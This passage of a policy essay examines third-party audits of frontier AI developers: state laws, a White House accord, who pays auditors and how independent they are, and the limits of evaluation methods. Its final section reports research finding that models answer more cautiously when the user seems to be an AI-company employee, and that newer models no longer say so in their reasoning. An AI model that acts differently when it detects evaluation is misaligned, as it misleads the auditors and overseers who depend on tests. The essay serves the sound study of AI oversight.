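**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would also cost roughly $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that had it done. Bad publicity may deter the largest companies more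 than the fine does.

Illinois will probably at least avoid the "null compliance" that made New York City's hiring law hard to assess. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders will know which companies should have published an audit. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

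### California, New York, Virginia and the EU's code

Illinois combined an annual audit requirement with rules similar to those other states had already adopted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Those two laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither has an equivalent of the annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

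*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. The report argues that California needs to strengthen its supply of outside evaluators for this to work.

Two more Californian laws address the supply of auditors. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. These descriptions come from Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid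 the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigned for such rules, suggesting wording for the Illinois bill and testifying on the Californian ones.

For now, Illinois requires an audit but has no licensed auditors, while California is setting up a registry of auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor. A registry could keep out firms that certify anything for a fee. It could also cause trouble for uninvited testers such as Buolamwini and Gebru, depending on how broadly California interprets "AI audit".

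The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that develop the most capable models to have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model's systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because the evaluation covers the model, an evaluator could complete it without learning much about how the company makes decisions.

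### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight that the two-page document calls for:

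- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord sets out a sensible structure, which resembles the Three Lines Model that Schuett wanted frontier developers to adopt, with an outside auditor added. But it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

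The accord contained no deadlines. After a meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House announced some. (Its statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
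| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards the auditors need. The board committees might meet before the auditors have examined anything, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also write the standards themselves.

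The auditor's task is also less clear than it was in September. The accord asked outsiders to assess whether a company's controls were working. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that each company will now hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean a thorough examination of the company or a few tests of a model.

Some companies had already begun. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. If he is right on both points,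 the accord requires less access than Altman promised.

Illinois lets developers satisfy part of its law by following an equivalent federal one, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own, so a voluntary accord would be unlikely to qualify.

### Who pays

The accord doesn't say who may conduct an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and customers might not be able to tell the difference. The criticism is accurate, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules about qualifications.

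Under the accord, the Illinois law and the Digital Services Act, the audited company chooses its auditor. Illinois and the EU forbid fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because auditors may still worry about losing next year's contract if their report is unfavourable. At AAL-3 and above, they require funding from a source other than the audited company. An Illinois audit that the developer pays for therefore can't reach AAL-3, however good the auditor's access is.

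Financial regulators also worry when an auditor depends too much on one client, and often use a threshold of 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A specialist in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that threshold, though a large accounting firm wouldn't. If the specialist audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide about 17% of its revenue.

A shared fund would be a better solution, and the trial of pooled payment for environmental auditors gives some evidence that it works. The Illinois Act already makes large frontier developers share the state's cost of administering it. The legislature could collect audit fees in the same way and let the state assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord sets a year-end deadline for hiring without providing an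 alternative way to pay.

### Friends, former colleagues and funders

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but critics still doubt its independence. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated the people they were auditing, would normally have to step aside.

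Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that evaluators such as METR work inside every frontier company, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. That power is a more serious problem than the friendships. A law like the one in Illinois would partly solve it by requiring developers to have an auditor, although they could still replace one they disliked.

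Auditors who work inside a company may also befriend its staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who imagines auditors enjoying Friday drinks with the staff and then finding it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both may have a professional interest in this work, since Chiodo says he has audited around 30 AI companies and Edwards directs a consultancy. Yet Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. Auditors may therefore learn too little without the close contact that could make them too friendly. Rotating auditors might help, as might the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between developers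 and auditors.

Other critics focus on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to the movement. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that many members belong to a network that grew on the movement's money, and that the same people recur in it. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, has worked for both OpenAI and a philanthropic fund, Longview Philanthropy.

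Social ties and funding ties would probably push an auditor in opposite directions. An auditor with friends at a company has a reason to go easy on it, while funders who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results. Readers might therefore consider whether friendship influenced a reassuring report, or whether funding influenced an alarming one. They can do this only if auditors disclose both kinds of tie. METR has disclosed its social ties.

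Government auditors wouldn't necessarily be more independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, the US government's AI safety centre, had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants the industry to advance quickly may not welcome an unfavourable audit.

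### Accountants or AI researchers

Very few people are qualified to do these audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, since nobody else can properly check that part of the work. Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They fear that excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors.

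People in this small field change sides easily. Since finishing their work on the report *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

Accounting and assurance firms could supply many more auditors. They know how to examine internal controls, document evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but most have little experience of testing whether a model is hiding its capabilities. Technical non-profits have the opposite strengths. Desai thinks an audit needs both kinds of expertise, and the Illinois law appears to require both. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a technical firm.

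The AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, already offer a joint service that combines a standard review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Such partnerships seem the most realistic way to audit a frontier developer soon. Brundage and colleagues would put one lead auditor in charge of the whole audit to ensure that either the accountants or the testers cover each risk.

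An auditor can approve bad accounts even when its reputation is at stake. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with a great deal to lose, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud, and then collapsed. The Transparency Coalition uses the case to argue, as supporters of audits often do, that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest. After the Enron scandal and others, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to set standards, inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. No such body exists for frontier AI, and the accord doesn't propose one.

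### Methods that lag behind the models

Even a well-paid, independent and expert auditor would have to use immature methods. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while many questions about the science remained.

A new difficulty is that models may behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the information about the user. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when that information suggested the user worked at an AI company. The effect is harder to spot in newer models because their written reasoning no longer mentions identifying the user, as that of older models sometimes did. An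 outside evaluator working inside a company with an employee's account might therefore see a slightly more careful model than the public does.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that reading a random selection of real conversations won't help people anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. Transluce stands to gain from greater demand for new testing methods. An auditor could use both real conversations, to measure how often known failures occur, and deliberate tests, which can reveal dangers that are still rare.

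Brundage and colleagues recommend a regular review once or twice a year, another after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks of anything that can change from day to day. Illinois requires only the annual audit, so a developer may release several major models between audits.
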